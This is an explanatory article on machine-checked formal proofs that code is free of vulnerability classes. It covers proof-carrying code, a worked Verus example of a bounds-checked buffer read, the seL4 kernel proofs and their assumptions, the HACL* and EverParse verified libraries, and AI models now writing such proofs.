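# AI-Written Formal Proofs That Code Is Free of Whole Classes of Vulnerability

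## What a machine-checked proof about code establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a precisely stated property, for example that it never reads memory outside its own buffers. In a machine-checked proof, every step is explicit, so a second program, the proof checker, can check each step and accept or reject the proof. For decades, such proofs took so much expert labour that hardly any everyday software had one. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the AI model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic says it undertook the work because AI systems now find and exploit bugs easily, so the usual defences no longer suffice.

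### Confirming a bug and certifying its absence

One input is enough to confirm a bug. In March 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a bug in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video in most browsers and phones. An 83-byte file makes FFmpeg's decoder for the Dirac video format write 18,432 bytes past the end of a 53,760-byte buffer. According to Anthropic's advisory, *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* (2026), the size and position of the write depended on numbers in the file, which the code never compared with the size of the buffer. Anyone can confirm the bug by running the decoder on the file under AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program at an illegal memory access. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found with an earlier model and that all of them turned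 out to be real, which it attributes to tools of this kind.

Confirming a bug is this easy only when the failure is visible. A logic bug breaks a rule the developers had in mind without crashing the program. For example, a server might show one customer another customer's invoice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to work out the rule before showing that the program breaks it.

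A claim that code is free of a given bug is a claim about every possible input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, one can try them all. A function of a single 8-bit number has 256 inputs, so testing all of them is a proof. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Many real inputs are far larger, such as video files, which can be millions of bytes long.

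Testers instead use fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet its decoder for the common H.264 format still contained a 16-year-old vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues explain that the decoder uses a table to record which slice of the picture each block belongs to. The table's entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 marks a position that belongs to no slice, but the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the same number as the marker, so the decoder treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and writes out of bounds. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to an Anthropic figure that PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so nearly all of those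 runs tested the same harmless case.

A long fuzzing run that finds nothing might still support a probability estimate. *STADS* (2018), which models fuzzing on the discovery of new species in ecology, proposes estimating U, the chance that the next generated input will show behaviour not seen so far. A new vulnerability would be new behaviour, so U is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical. It argues that after 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding, it is unclear what to believe about the number of flaws that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. This method is hard to apply to crashes because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the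 two samples are not statistically independent.

The two papers are compatible, because U is about the next input from one particular fuzzer and the scepticism is about the flaws left in the program. Those flaws matter more for security, because an attacker who has read the code can deliberately build the frame with 65,536 slices instead of drawing inputs at random.

The 2023 analysis also argues that program verification gives little or no evidence about vulnerabilities still undiscovered. This is fair if "vulnerability" means anything an attacker could use, because a proof does not estimate how many unknown flaws remain. It does rule out one defined kind of failure for every input its assumptions allow. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, the manual of a toolchain for high-assurance components, distinguishes proofs from test campaigns in the same way.

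### The parts of a certificate

A certificate consists of a named piece of code, a specification and a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification. The specification states in a formal language what the code must or must not do. The recipient runs a proof checker on the certificate, but must still trust the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. This includes the checker, the specification and the machine model, a formal description of how the processor or the programming language behaves.

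The practice of shipping code together with a proof dates to work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let untrusted users run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, where one stray memory access can crash the machine. The programs were packet filters, which pick out the network packets an application needs. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general method and proved it sound.

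The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the condition under which each is safe. A mechanical procedure turns a program and the policy into one logical formula, the verification condition. If that formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer of the code finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code. The host computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. Because the host recomputes the formula, any change made to the program on the way also changes the formula, and the old proof passes only if the altered program is also safe.

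Computing the formula is mechanical and works backwards through the program. At a return instruction, the formula is whatever must hold at the end. At an instruction that loads a value from memory, it requires that the address is safe to read and that the formula for the rest of the program holds with the loaded value filled in. At a branch, it covers both paths, each under its own condition.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. Each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as "from A, and from 'A implies B', conclude B". The checker only has to compare each line with its rule. A simple version of the checking algorithm that Necula used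 fits in a couple of pages of code. Necula and Lee's packet filters took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check. They needed checking only once and then ran without any checks, about ten times as fast as equivalent filters for the interpreter that operating systems used at the time. Necula nevertheless doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, because somebody had to find the proofs.

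A proof checked this way can come from an unreliable source. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore counts proof-writing among the best uses of language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, which can be wrong or even empty. Checkers can also have flaws.

A proof's author also leaves some gaps open deliberately. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), which uses Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, lists four components of a verified project: code, specifications, proofs and a trusted library. The trusted library holds definitions and facts that the project takes as given, some of them axioms (statements accepted without proof). While a proof is unfinished, its author can write `admit()` in place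 of the missing part, and Verus accepts the claim without proof. The statement `assume` is as powerful. The Verus guide shows that after `assume(false)`, Verus accepts that 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore has to search it for such statements, and the guide's *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the forms they can take.

Even a complete proof requires some trust. The seL4 operating system kernel's *What the Proofs Assume* lists among its assumptions that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works correctly. It adds that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world.

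### Vulnerability classes as properties

A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw defined by its mechanism. To prove that a program has no flaws of that kind, someone has to rule out the mechanism with a condition that must hold at particular points in the program.

A program has no out-of-bounds accesses if, wherever it uses position i of a buffer with n elements, i is at least 0 and less than n.

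Integer overflow happens because machine integers have a fixed width. An unsigned 8-bit number goes up to 255, so 200 + 100 wraps around to 44. Code is free of overflow if the true mathematical result of every operation fits in the type that has to hold it. A wrong sum can do damage when the program uses it as a size or position. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system that depended on overflow. A subtraction overflowed in two comparisons, so one number counted as both below one limit and above another, and the kernel wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

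Use after free, in which a program frees a block of memory and later uses an old pointer to it, is harder to express because it concerns the memory's history. The proof must show that the block is still allocated at every use. The Rust compiler checks most such cases through types that track which part of a program owns each value. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts five operations in code marked `unsafe` that the compiler does not check for memory safety, such as following a raw pointer. For such code, *Verus* (2023) introduces permissions, which are tokens that exist only in the proof and cannot be duplicated. Each access to the block requires its token, and freeing the block uses the token up, so the verifier rejects any later access.

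When a Rust program encounters an unrecoverable error, it executes a `panic` statement and crashes. Prusti, a prototype verifier for Rust, proves by default that no execution can reach a `panic` statement.

The conditions on buffer positions and freed blocks are both part of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it is not entitled to use. A practical advantage of these conditions is that the same wording fits every program. Functional correctness, the property that a program computes exactly what its specification says, needs a separate specification for each program. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* sorts most bugs in cryptographic libraries into these two kinds and a third, side channels, where for instance a program's timing depends on a secret key. A proof of memory safety does not rule out bugs of the other two kinds.

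### Solver-backed verifiers and proof assistants

Two families of tools produce machine-checked proofs about code. The first is solver-backed verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus and F*. The programmer adds specifications to the code, and the tool computes formulas much as Necula's procedure did and passes them to an automatic solver such as Z3. The solver searches for a counterexample, a set of values that satisfies all the assumptions but violates the conclusion. If it establishes that none exists, the formula is proved, often with no further help from the programmer. But the solver can also stop without an answer. According to the Verus guide, solvers usually cannot carry out proofs by induction on their own, so the programmer has to supply the intermediate steps. An error message from Verus therefore means that it found no proof, and the code may still be correct.

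Rocq, Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants. The author builds a proof step by step, using automation where it helps, and a small core called the kernel checks the result. seL4's developers chose Isabelle/HOL, which its makers designed to minimize the trusted code. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls proof assistants the most powerful and trustworthy tools in the field, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write.

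The choice of proof tool affects what a recipient can check. A recipient can recheck a Lean or Rocq proof with the kernel, and only the kernel has to be right about the logic. With Verus, the recipient gets annotated source code and reruns the verifier and the solver, so both of these large programs are in the trusted computing base. The compiler is too, because Verus does not aim to verify itself or the compilers that turn Rust into machine code.

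### A worked example: reading part of a buffer

Suppose that a message arrives in a buffer of `size` bytes, and that a program has to copy out `len` bytes starting at position `off`. Both numbers come from the sender. An obvious safeguard is this:

```rust
if off + len <= size { /* copy the bytes */ }
```

If numbers are 8 bits wide, an offset of 250 plus a length of 10 is 260, which wraps around to 4. For a 100-byte buffer, the test passes because 4 is less than 100, and the copy starts 150 bytes beyond the end of the buffer. With 64-bit numbers, the attacker only needs larger values.

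RustSec's *Integer overflow in BytesMut::reserve* (2026) describes a real case of this mistake in `bytes`, a Rust library for handling byte buffers. The faulty line was `if v_capacity >= new_cap + offset`. When the sum wrapped, the library recorded more capacity than it had allocated, and later operations could go out of bounds. By default, Rust debug builds stop at an overflow and release builds wrap, so the flaw appeared only in the builds that users run.

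Verus refuses the safeguard with the message "possible arithmetic underflow/overflow". As the Verus guide's *Proving Absence of Overflow* explains, the developer must show for every operation in executable code that its result fits. The repair is to avoid the addition:

```rust
if off <= size && len <= size - off { /* copy the bytes */ }
```

The program evaluates the right-hand test only if the left-hand one succeeds, so the subtraction cannot go below zero. The same two conditions can serve as the precondition of a function that does the copying:

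```rust
fn read_bytes(buf: &Vec<u8>, off: usize, len: usize) -> (result: Vec<u8>)
    requires
        off <= buf.len(),
        len <= buf.len() - off,
    ensures
        result.len() == len,
        forall|j: int| 0 <= j < len ==> result[j] == buf[off + j],
{
    let mut out: Vec<u8> = Vec::new();
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < len
        invariant
            i <= len,
            off <= buf.len(),
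            len <= buf.len() - off,
            out.len() == i,
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> out[j] == buf[off + j],
        decreases len - i,
    {
        out.push(buf[off + i]);
        i = i + 1;
    }
    out
}
```

The lines after `requires` are the precondition, which must hold whenever other code calls the function. The lines after `ensures` are the postcondition, which the function guarantees when the precondition holds: the result has `len` elements, and element j of the result equals element `off + j` of the buffer. Verus removes all these lines after the check, so they add no run-time overhead. Numbers in these lines are mathematical integers, which never wrap, so `off + len <= buf.len()` would also have been a correct precondition, although the same expression is a bug in executable code.

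The loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The Verus guide's *Loops and invariants* lists three requirements. The invariant must hold on entry, which it does here because `i` is 0 and `out` is empty. Each pass must preserve it, and here each pass appends one correct byte and raises `i` by one. The invariant must also be strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point `i` is no longer less than `len`, and the invariant guarantees that `i` is at most `len`, so the two are equal and `out` contains all the requested bytes. The two lines about `off` and `len` repeat the precondition because Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, and by default the loop does not inherit the precondition. The `decreases` line names a quantity that shrinks with every pass, which shows that the loop ends.

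The risky expression is `buf[off + i]`. Inside the loop, `i` is less than `len`, and `len` is at most `buf.len() - off`, so `off + i` is less than `buf.len()`. This inequality shows that the access is within bounds and that the addition does not overflow. Verus needs a loop invariant to establish these facts. In the Verus guide's *Devising Loop Invariants*, a similar function without an invariant produces two errors, an unproved postcondition and a possible overflow.

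Once Verus accepts the function, then for every buffer, offset and length that satisfy the precondition, the function reads only inside the buffer, finishes, and returns exactly the bytes requested. The specification doesn't cover whether the sender has a right to see those bytes, so if another user's password lies in that part of the buffer, the function returns it and still meets its specification.

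Because of the precondition, every call to `read_bytes` in verified code needs a proof that its arguments satisfy the two conditions. Without one, Verus reports "precondition not satisfied". When Verus checks the caller, it uses only the contract of `read_bytes`, not its body, so it can verify large programs one function at a time. The caller can satisfy the requirement with a run-time check, or pass it on to its own callers through another precondition.

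At some point the chain reaches code that nobody has verified, and there Verus can enforce nothing. With the ordinary Rust indexing in `read_bytes`, a bad call from such code would end in a panic, because Rust has its own bounds check. But the Verus guide's *Memory safety is conditional on verification* shows an indexing function that leaves the check out, since the precondition makes it superfluous. A bad call to that one reads outside the buffer. The Verus guide's *Calling verified code from unverified code* accordingly advises developers to have no preconditions on functions open to outsiders, and to put a wrapper around any function that needs one:

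```rust
pub fn try_read(buf: &Vec<u8>, off: usize, len: usize) -> Option<Vec<u8>> {
    if off <= buf.len() && len <= buf.len() - off {
        Some(read_bytes(buf, off, len))
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

Verus checks that the test guarantees what the call inside it requires. On a 64-bit machine, `off` and `len` together occupy 16 bytes, so the proof covers all 2¹²⁸ combinations of the two, for a buffer of any length. The proof does not cover the code on the other side of the wrapper. Over a decade, Cryspen, which develops verified cryptographic software, has repeatedly seen bugs in unverified wrappers and interface code, while the large verified components behind them stayed free of bugs.

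## seL4: an operating system kernel proved correct by hand

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undo every other protection on the machine. A microkernel limits that risk by being small. It isolates programs from one another and passes messages between them, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel from the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof of the kernel's functional correctness, to their knowledge the first for a complete general-purpose kernel.

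The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code. The other 1,200 start the kernel when the machine boots.

### Refinement

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel, all in Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification, at 4,900 lines, defines what each system call does. The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms, and a tool translates it from a prototype written in Haskell. The most detailed description is the C code itself, which another tool reads into Isabelle using a formal model of C.

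The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first ready thread. The C code implements this search with pointers and packed bit fields.

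A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that pairs each state of the lower level with the matching states of the higher one. Suppose R pairs the concrete state s with the abstract state σ, and the C code can go from s to s′. The proof must show that the abstract specification can go from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every step, no sequence of steps can take the C code outside the specification. The proof assumes user programs can change anything they have access to, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

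The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The abstract specification would allow a scheduler that always chose the idle thread, so the priority rule is guaranteed only because the C code also refines the executable specification.

The proof lets people reason about the simpler abstract specification instead of the C code. If every abstract operation that starts with property P ends with property Q, the same is true of the C code. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has exactly the bugs of its specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about, and that the proof eliminates whole classes of bugs.

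### Which vulnerability classes the theorem excludes

C permits many operations whose result the language does not define, such as following a null pointer. Isabelle generates a proof obligation for each place where the kernel's code could perform such an operation. The proof therefore shows that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never follows a null or misaligned pointer and never crashes. Every system call finishes, and no malformed argument can subvert the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* also lists buffer overflows, memory leaks and pointers to the wrong type of data among the errors that the proof rules out.

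Ruling out use after free took more work. seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program rights to one object. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, no reference to the old contents may remain anywhere in the system. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether any other capabilities were derived from the block's capability. These are called its descendants. The proof justifies this shortcut with several invariants. Every object still in use has a capability, and any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own, so if there are no descendants, nothing in the block is in use. Another invariant, that references between objects can be traced in both directions, then rules out leftover references.

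The team proved more than 150 such invariants, and every kernel operation has to preserve all of them. These proofs took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step, from the abstract to the executable specification.

The programmers also made the code easier to prove. They avoided `goto`, calls through function pointers and pointers to local variables. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for them at a few chosen points, because the proof has to cover everything that might happen at each interruption. It also runs on a single processor core. The proofs still covered only single-core configurations in 2026 (Heiser, *seL4*).

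Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many of the bugs the proof exposed were simple. On Arm, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code compared the result with null. The first refinement step had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

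### What the proof cost

The usual figure of 20 person-years covers the proof and its tools but not the writing of the kernel. Klein and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| Reusable language models, proof tools and libraries | about 9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |

The first refinement step took 8 of the 11 person-years, and the step down to C took less than 3. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for every line of C. The team estimated that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years of proof if it could reuse the tools, or 8 person-years including the kernel itself. That total is twice what a standard cost model predicted for writing seL4 in the ordinary way, with no assurance.

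Klein and colleagues also compared the cost of the proof with that of conventional security certification. At a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, certifying seL4 to a high level would have cost $87 million. Slides by Heiser (2009) put the cost of the verification project at $6 million. The comparison is only a rough guide, because it comes from the kernel's own developers and compares an actual cost with a rule-of-thumb estimate.

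Larger programs take disproportionately more effort to verify. In the 2026 article, Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Dividing a program into independent modules reduces the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

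### Security properties and the compiled binary

Functional correctness does not guarantee that the specification itself is secure, so later proofs established three security properties of the specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) defines them. Integrity means that an application cannot modify data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with another application's access to resources. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation. All three depend on a correct configuration. If the system's designer gives two programs a shared channel, the kernel lets them use it.

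Confidentiality is the hardest property to carry over from the specification to the code. It requires that an unauthorised program sees the same thing in any two runs of the system that differ only in a secret. If a specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread, the code could make the choice depend on the secret and still refine the specification. A confidentiality proof therefore has to exclude such choices.

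The 2009 proof also stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler. seL4's developers used GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may treat ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the proof. A later toolchain shows that the compiled binary behaves the same way as the C code as formalized in the proof. GCC can therefore have bugs, as long as it compiled this kernel correctly. The toolchain uses the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which seL4's developers note give less assurance than Isabelle.

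These guarantees vary by processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the proofs extend to the binary for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026.

### Bugs in the assumptions

The proof assumes that the hardware works, that the boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state, and that the assembly code is correct. On Arm, the kernel now has about 340 lines of assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly. The proof also assumes that devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. Processors often have a unit that can restrict such devices, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes it into account.

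The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two bugs that affected verified configurations. In the more serious one, a program with enough rights could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors by requesting a cache operation on a page that was no longer mapped, which the kernel did not check for. The proof had assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. The other bug let one thread overwrite another thread's value of a processor register, because the kernel did not switch that register properly between threads. The proof also assumes that this switching is correct. On 32-bit Arm, both bugs had been present in every earlier version.

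The same release fixed a flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel, in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors. The security fixes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) also affected only unverified configurations or unverified parts of the kernel. For release 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed. So the proofs' list of assumptions has helped developers and auditors decide where to look for flaws, but attackers can use it too.

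### Timing channels

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a different kind of gap. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a test such as `off <= size` and starts executing the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but by then it may have read memory beyond the buffer and left traces of what it read in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can work out what was read by measuring which later accesses are fast. A program with proven bounds checks can still leak data this way, because the proof covers only instructions whose results the processor keeps.

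seL4's machine model has no notion of how long an instruction takes. As Heiser explains, the official descriptions of processors leave timing out on purpose, so a proof based on them cannot exclude leaks through timing. The confidentiality theorem remains true, but it covers only information that passes through storage in the model. Functional correctness and integrity do not depend on this limit.

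Researchers at the University of New South Wales are trying to extend the theorem to cover "time protection". *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how the operating system gives programs separate parts of the shared caches. When it switches between programs, it clears the processor core's own caches and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. An earlier approach to proving this for seL4 broke many of its existing correctness proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference abstracts, Sison has since removed the main cause of this breakage, but the proof is unfinished.

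### Attack exercises

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers put the kernel on the mission computer of the Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A team of professional attackers started with control of a Linux virtual machine on board but failed to break out of it and disrupt the flight. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

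An exercise of this kind is still a test, and the attackers had limited time. It adds to the proof, though, because real attackers can also target the hardware, the boot code and the configuration. The results are evidence about those parts too, but much weaker evidence than a theorem.

### Keeping the proof current

Whenever the code changes, the proof must be updated. Klein and colleagues found that the effort depended less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it affected. One new system call, which combined existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a single-use capability changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. Adding interrupts and the Arm memory system took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof.

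By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. Some of the upkeep now takes less work. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) report that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that the proofs carried over to one new platform without any work by proof engineers.

AI systems can now write many of the individual proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025, on a sample seL4 theorem. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant Isabelle, because they misused a proof command specific to this kind of verification. The paper's system, Stepwise, builds a proof one step at a time. A language model trained on existing proofs suggests the next step, Isabelle tests it, and conventional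 tools repair rejected steps and finish the easier parts.

Stepwise proved 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark, as listed in Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* (2026). Sledgehammer, Isabelle's established automatic proof tool, proved 40.3%, and two earlier methods based on language models proved 5.6% and 7.8%. The benchmark has 1,968 theorems, according to gentic.news.

Stepwise had less to do than the seL4 team, so its result doesn't show that it could have done three quarters of the original work. The benchmark supplies each theorem's statement, whereas the team also had to work out which invariants to prove and change the kernel when one turned out to be false. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. A better test is a kernel with no earlier proof to learn from, such as the teaching kernel xv6, for which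 AI systems wrote proofs in 2026.

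## HACL*: verified cryptography in everyday software, and its AI-assisted successor

To benefit from seL4's proof, a company has to build its product on seL4. Verified cryptography is easier to adopt, because developers can replace a program's routines one at a time with verified ones that compute the same functions. HACL* is a library of such routines that began at the French research institute Inria and Microsoft Research. The 2017 paper *HACL∗*, by Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, presented a first version with about 7,000 lines of C.

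Cryptography also suits proof because published standards define exactly what each routine must compute, and a tiny mistake can expose a key. Between 2016 and the paper's publication, the widely used OpenSSL library had 11 vulnerability notices for its core routines. Six were for memory errors, three for timing leaks and two for wrong arithmetic on large numbers. HACL* has a guarantee against each kind: memory safety, secret independence and functional correctness.

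### Code and proof in one language

A HACL* developer writes each routine twice in F*, which is both a solver-backed verifier and a programming language. The first version is the specification, written with mathematical integers and without regard to memory or speed. The second is an efficient implementation in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C. F* uses the solver Z3 to check that the implementation always computes what the specification defines. A compiler then removes the proofs and translates the implementation into readable C.

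Poly1305, which computes a code that reveals whether anyone has altered a message, shows why the specification and the implementation differ. It works with numbers modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. In the specification, addition is one line that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder. Ordinary processors have no 130-bit integers, so the implementation splits each number into three pieces of 42 or 44 bits and keeps each piece in a 64-bit word. It adds two numbers piece by piece and can leave the carries for later because every word has at least 20 spare bits.

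The proof connects the versions through a function, eval, that converts three pieces back into the number they represent. If the implementation adds b to a and stores the result as a′, the postcondition is

eval(a′) = (eval(a) + eval(b)) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5).

The preconditions require that both buffers exist, that they do not overlap, and that none of the three sums exceeds 64 bits. A forgotten carry, a classic bug in this kind of code, would make it impossible to prove that every caller meets the last condition.

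The specification for SHA-256, a hash function that computes a short fingerprint of a message, is 70 lines long, compared with 25 pages in the standard. The implementation and its proof annotations take 622 lines and produce 313 lines of C. The developers tested the specifications on the standards' sample inputs but found that the usual samples miss some revealing cases, such as a 55-byte message, the longest that fits into a single 64-byte block with its padding. They therefore recommend that people also read the specifications closely.

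Users of HACL* have to trust F*, Z3 and the compiler that produces the C code. They must also trust their C compiler, unless they use CompCert, which has its own correctness proof.

### Secret independence

A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a key through the time it takes. For example, if it compares a secret code with an attacker's guess byte by byte and stops at the first difference, it runs longer when the attacker has more of the initial bytes right. A table lookup at a secret position can also leak information, because it changes which data are in the processor's cache.

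Code is secret-independent if no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. HACL* enforces this with a separate type for secret integers. A program can turn a public integer into a secret one but not the reverse. It cannot branch on a secret integer, use it as an array index, or divide by it, since division takes varying time on most processors. To compare two secrets, it computes a mask that is all ones if they are equal and all zeros if not. The mask is also secret, but the program can use it to choose between x and y without branching, by computing (mask AND x) OR (NOT mask AND y).

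The theorem behind this has the same form as seL4's confidentiality theorem, but here the attacker observes every branch and every memory address.

This stops timing leaks through branches and through cache accesses at secret addresses. It does not stop attacks that measure power consumption or that use the hardware timing channels that limit seL4's guarantee. Some older or smaller processors also take varying time to multiply, a leak that Zinzindohoué and colleagues left for future work. The theorem covers the C code but not the machine code that an ordinary C compiler produces from it, and Cryspen warns that compilers can turn branch-free code back into code with branches.

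The HACL* team avoided the compiler problem for some routines by writing them in assembly language with a tool called Vale. A program that has itself been proven sound then tracks secrets through the assembly instructions. On code ported from OpenSSL, this analysis revealed that the original OpenSSL code left secret data in memory after it finished.

### From a research library to Firefox, Linux and Python

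HACL* was part of Project Everest, a larger programme begun in 2016 to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Mozilla was already working to bring HACL* code into Firefox's cryptographic library in 2017, and Cryspen dates HACL*'s use from that year. In June 2026, *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, listed Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and the WireGuard VPN among the products with code from the programme.

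Adopters cared about speed as well as proof. In 2017, researchers published a very fast implementation of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a shared key, that used new Intel instructions. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested until testing revealed several bugs. The Everest team verified an implementation based on the same instructions, and it was faster than any other known at the time. EverCrypt, another part of Everest, puts the verified C and assembly routines behind one interface, so a developer can switch hash functions by changing one line.

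By 2026, HACL* had about 245,000 lines of source code, specifications and proofs, from which the tools generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is fewer than two lines of source for each line of output, compared with 23 lines of proof for each line of C in seL4. The ratio is lower partly because the tools generate many variants of a routine from one general proof. In an extreme case, 40,000 lines for a family of key-exchange protocols could yield more than three million lines of C. The size of a generated library is therefore a poor measure of how much separate proof work went into it.

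The project never reached one of its goals, a machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on keys. Correct encryption routines do not protect a connection if the protocol around them is wrong.

### EverParse and the parsing of untrusted input

A parser reads raw bytes and identifies the fields in them. If it uses a length field from an attacker without properly checking it, it can read outside its buffer, which the faulty safeguard before `read_bytes` would also allow. EverParse, also from Everest, generates parsers without this class of flaw.

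An engineer describes a message format, including its fields and the limits on their values, in a language called 3D. EverParse then generates C code that checks incoming messages against the description. It can do this for many formats because its developers built a library of small parsers, proved them correct, and proved that combining correct parsers produces another correct parser. F* simplifies the result into ordinary code. A new format therefore needs a description but no new handwritten proof.

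Since 2021, Microsoft's cloud service Azure has used EverParse code on every message that passes in either direction through its network virtualization software. This software handles traffic for customers' virtual machines, and a customer could be malicious, so the code checks each message's outer headers before the rest of the system relies on them.

Most of the remaining work is in writing the format description. Engineers can start from a document when the format is a public standard, but Ahman and colleagues found that for Microsoft's own formats, working out what the existing software accepted could take substantial effort. If the description is wrong, EverParse produces a safe parser for the wrong format.

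### Flaws in and around verified libraries

Cryspen reports that in nine years, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of C support code around the generated routines, for example in how it ordered bytes on processors the team had not tested.

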